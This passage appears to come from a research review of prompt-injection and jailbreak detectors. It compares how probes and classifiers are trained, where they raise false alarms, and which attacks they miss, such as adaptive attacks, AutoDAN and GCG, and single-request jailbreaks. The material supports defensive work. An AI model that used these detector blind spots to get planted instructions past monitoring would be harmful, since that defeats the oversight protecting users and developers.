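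PIGuard's public training data explains the result. It includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. None of the attack strings in the BIPIA test appear in that data, so PIGuard hadn't memorised them, but it was trained on many attacks of the same kind in the same contexts.

PIGuard had trained on 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. When the author planted all 62 in τ-bench's product names, PIGuard caught 52% of the outputs containing an attack it had trained on and 56% of those containing one it hadn't. With only nine unfamiliar attacks, a modest benefit from familiarity could have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign of a large one. Horizon-Labs, which had trained on structured tool outputs with planted instructions, did best on both agent benchmarks. A search of the five most relevant sources in its training data found no overlap with either benchmark's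 attacks.

A detector seems to learn from attack examples what an attack looks like in a particular kind of text. This helps a developer who knows what the agent will read, but gives much less protection against an attacker who can choose where and how to write.

### Probes that learn the conversation

The harmless half of the training data can mislead a detector just as badly. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* studies probes that check an agent each time it is about to act. In the usual training data, the positive examples are moments when the agent has just read an injection, and the negative examples are earlier or later moments from the same attacked runs. The two groups therefore differ in when they occur and how much text the agent has just read, as well as in whether that text contains an injection.

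The researchers tested how well a classifier could do using only these differences. They trained it on seven numbers, four describing the position in the conversation and three describing the length of the text, without access to the model or the text itself. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.98, close to that of the probes.

They then built fairer tests. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and an attacker has added an order to send money elsewhere, formatted as a message to the agent. The clean twin of this attack is the same point in the same task without the added text. A harmless look-alike keeps the formatted message but replaces the order with a notice that a meeting has moved. At their default threshold, standard probes flagged a median 80% of clean twins and 98% of look-alikes, so they had mostly learned to recognize the point in the task and the formatting.

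The remedy is to add such cases to the training data as matched negatives. The table shows median results over six models for the same type of classifier trained with and without them. "Familiar" applications appeared in the training data, but with different tasks.

| Applications and training data | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged | Unformatted attacks flagged | Successful attacks caught |
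|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, usual data | 59% | 95% | 97% | 91% |
| Familiar, matched negatives | 17% | 11% | 96% | 95% |
| New, usual data | 39% | 81% | 89% | 69% |
| New, matched negatives | 6% | 10% | 58% | 82% |

In familiar applications, false alarms on clean twins fell from 41–80%, depending on the model, to 4–27%. The last column counts only attacks that the agent fell for, and it uses a stricter threshold, set to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications. The fall in false alarms and the 95% detection rate therefore come from different detector settings. At the stricter threshold, the gain in detection is small, but matched negatives still cut false alarms on look-alikes from 44% to 2%.

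Harmless examples reduce false alarms on look-alikes more when they match the attacks. Adding clean twins alone cut false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of harmless moments from other points in the conversation cut them only to 45%. More ordinary text is easy to collect, but it wouldn't have reduced these false alarms as much.

Training with matched negatives can lower detection in new applications. At the default threshold, the probe trained with them flagged 58% of attacks written without special formatting, compared with 89% for the same probe trained without them. For successful attacks, the effect depends on how the builder sets the threshold. With the threshold carried over from the training applications, matched negatives raised detection from 69% to 82%. With a threshold set on the new application's own normal traffic, they lowered it from 82% to 74%.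 The attacks missed in that case were often ones the agent had ignored anyway, though on two of the six models, missed attacks succeeded about as often as caught ones.

### Where look-alikes stop helping

Training on harmless look-alikes leaves more false alarms in formats the look-alikes don't cover. In familiar applications, it cut false alarms to 11% when harmless notices appeared in the format used for training. When the researchers put the notices into two other attack formats, which the probe had seen only in attacks, false alarms fell from 92% to 49%.

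*PIDS-Bench* reports a more severe limit. The researchers trained detectors on injections and ordinary prompts, then tested them on harmless prompts about security, such as a request for help in writing instructions that resist attack. They wrote some of these test prompts and took others from public collections of chats and instructions. They then added 419 harmless security-related prompts of their own to the training data and retrained the detectors. The best detector's false-alarm rate fell from 48% to 0.1% on the test prompts they had written, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the public ones.

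A second detector improved from 46% to 39% on the public prompts, which could be chance given the variation between training runs. Varying the number of added prompts from 100 to 419 made no consistent difference. Moving the threshold couldn't fix the problem either, because the best detector scored about a third of all the harmless security prompts above 0.9. The builders didn't try adding prompts from the public collections, which might have worked better. A builder who writes both the look-alikes and the test will probably overestimate the benefit.

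### Detecting an injection or a compromise

Training labels also determine whether a detector looks for the presence of an injection or for its effect on the model. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* compares five ways of reading a model's internal state on 2,000 injections per model, divided by whether the model did what the attacker wanted:

- PIShield is a probe trained to separate clean prompts from injected ones.
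- J-Lens translates activations into words, and a probe looks for words related to attacks.
- Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention has moved away from the user's instruction.
- Role Confusion measures how much the outside text resembles a system message in the model's activations.
- The exposure probe is trained to recognise that an agent has just read an injection.

The table gives AUROCs against the same 1,000 harmless inputs for each model.

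| Method | Qwen, attack worked | Qwen, attack failed | Gemma, attack worked | Gemma, attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting attacks that failed, and the other three were better at detecting attacks that worked. The researchers suggest that the model easily recognises a blatant injection, which makes it easier both to detect and to refuse. A subtler one leaves a weaker trace of recognition but may still take over the response. If so, a presence detector can score highly by detecting attacks that would have done no harm.

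Labels alone don't explain the split, because the exposure probe also learned from the presence of injections. Differences in wording could explain part of it. To get more successful attacks, the researchers rewrote some failed ones by adding a line telling the model to treat the injected instruction as controlling. On Gemma, 41% of the successful attacks contained such a line, so a method might have reacted to the line itself. But on Qwen the share was under 7%, and Attention Tracker's advantage on successful attacks was just as large.

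The paper also cites a more direct test by Qin and colleagues. Their probe detected the presence of an injection with a perfect AUROC, but its AUROC for predicting which attacks would succeed was only 0.707. A probe trained on successful and failed attacks reached 0.953. Those labels require running real attacks against a real model, so a builder who uses only benign data can't get them. The builder can still choose a signal closer to the harm, as Attention Tracker does with only a few artificial attacks to decide which parts of the model to monitor. None of the attacks in the comparison adapted to a detector's scores, and an attacker who could see where the model's attention went might learn to control it.

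### Four remedies

Adding known attacks to the training data protects against those attacks and close variants. It can also backfire, as when attack data nearly doubled the success of one benchmark's attacks against CommandSans. In LLMail-Inject, more teams defeated the text classifier trained on real attacks than defeated TaskTracker.

False-alarm rates vary. Horizon-Labs had almost no false alarms on tool outputs, but the three detectors that *PIDS-Bench* trained on injections flagged 38% to 47% of harmless security prompts before it added look-alikes. Two general safety classifiers flagged 15% and 18% of these prompts, but they caught fewer than half of the injections in the ordinary test.

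A builder can instead simulate an adaptive attacker during training, so that the attacks change as the detector does. Nasr and colleagues point out that image classifiers trained on a fixed set of attacks failed against new ones. Only attacks optimised during training produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack that the optimisation covered. DataSentinel fits this pattern, since it withstood its developers' own search for attacks but failed against attackers who searched differently. DataSentinel flagged most long harmless documents, but known-answer detection without simulated attacks flagged all of them, so it is unclear how simulating attacks affects false alarms.

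Harmless look-alikes mainly reduce false alarms. They help against an attacker only indirectly, because a builder with fewer false alarms can lower the threshold and catch more attacks. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* estimates that, with matched negatives and the stricter threshold, the number of tool outputs needing a slower second check would fall from 45,000 to 21,000 per million in familiar applications. Look-alikes also stop a probe from relying on position or formatting, which an attacker may be able to change. But they train it to treat text formatted like an attack as possibly harmless, which may benefit an attacker. Nobody has run an adaptive attack on these probes, so it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

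The last option is to retrain as attacks appear. Piet and colleagues retrained a detector weekly, using its own predictions as labels, and this worked as well as retraining with human labels. The method depends on the first detector being well trained. When that detector was trained on one week of human-labelled data instead of a month, self-labelling could no longer reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% with human labels.

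The retrained detector caught only 9% of AutoDAN prompts and 12% of GCG prompts, both automated attacks of a kind absent from its training data. Self-labelling could make such a failure permanent, because a jailbreak that the detector misses enters the next training set as a harmless example, and the next version learns to accept it.

Piet and colleagues therefore built a second detector that needs no training on attacks. When a model gives a harmful answer, this detector separates the harmful request from the text around it, inserts ten other harmful requests into that text one at a time, and checks whether the model answers those too. It flags the text if the answers cover at least five kinds of harm. Among prompts that had produced a harmful answer, it caught 51% of AutoDAN attacks and 79% of GCG attacks, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%.

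The second detector flags 1% of harmless prompts, ten times as many as the retrained detector at its strictest setting. It also works only after the model has answered, so its main use is to find new attacks for people to add to the training data. It looks for the ability to work with many requests, which a general-purpose jailbreak must have. It misses jailbreaks written for one request, which are enough for an attacker who wants the answer to a single question.
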